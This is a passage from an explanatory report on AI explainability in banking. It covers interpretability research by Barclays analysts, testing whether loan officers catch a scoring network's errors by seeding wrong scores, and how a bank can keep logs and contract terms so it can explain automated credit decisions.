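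Tatsat and Shater, who work in quantitative analytics at Barclays, studied the internals of language models in *Beyond the Black Box* (2025). Their experiments covered trading strategies, sentiment analysis, bias and the detection of hallucinations. They describe the approach as not yet widely adopted. In October 2026 they discussed a method for monitoring AI by studying its internals on a podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026). These sources are good evidence that staff at a large bank are researching the idea, but not that Barclays depends on it in daily business.

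A deployer can monitor how people use the system without access to its internals. The obvious measure, how often loan officers accept the network's recommendation, is hard to interpret because it combines acceptance of right and wrong recommendations. Suppose the network is right 95% of the time. If officers accept 98% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones, they accept 96.1% overall. If they instead accept 97% of the right ones and 79% of the wrong ones, the overall rate is still 96.1%, but they catch only about half as many errors.

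To tell these apart, the bank could mix in old applications whose outcomes it knows, attach deliberately wrong scores to some of them, and count how many the officers overrule. No real applicant would be affected. The bank could run the same check before and after changing the explanations on the officers' screens, to see whether the new ones helped.

### Owing an explanation without holding the evidence

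European law puts much of the duty to explain an automated decision on the organisation that uses the system. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), Jankov and Piernot argue that this organisation often lacks the evidence it needs. A decision may come from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions that several companies control. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds, or the processing that followed.

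Suppose the bank rents a language model to read payslips. In March the model records a customer's monthly income as €2,400 when the payslip says €4,200, and the scoring network refuses the loan. The customer complains in September, after the provider has replaced the model. The bank still has the payslip and the recorded figure, so it can see that the income was wrong and reconsider the application. But it can't rerun the old model to find out whether the error came from the layout of the payslip, the prompt or a fault in that version, so it can't easily tell how many other customers were affected.

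Asking the new model why the old one made the mistake would not help. It would probably produce a sensible explanation about misread digits, but that explanation would be a guess, because the new model took no part in the decision.

The bank can fix part of this itself by storing the full prompt, the settings, the cut-off and every intermediate result with each decision. For the rest, it depends on its contract, which could require the provider to give notice of changes, identify the exact version behind each output, and keep old versions available for as long as customers can bring claims. Some providers will refuse, or will agree to answer questions only from a regulator or an independent auditor. The bank should find that out before it uses the model for decisions it has to explain, because after a complaint it may be too late to recover the evidence.
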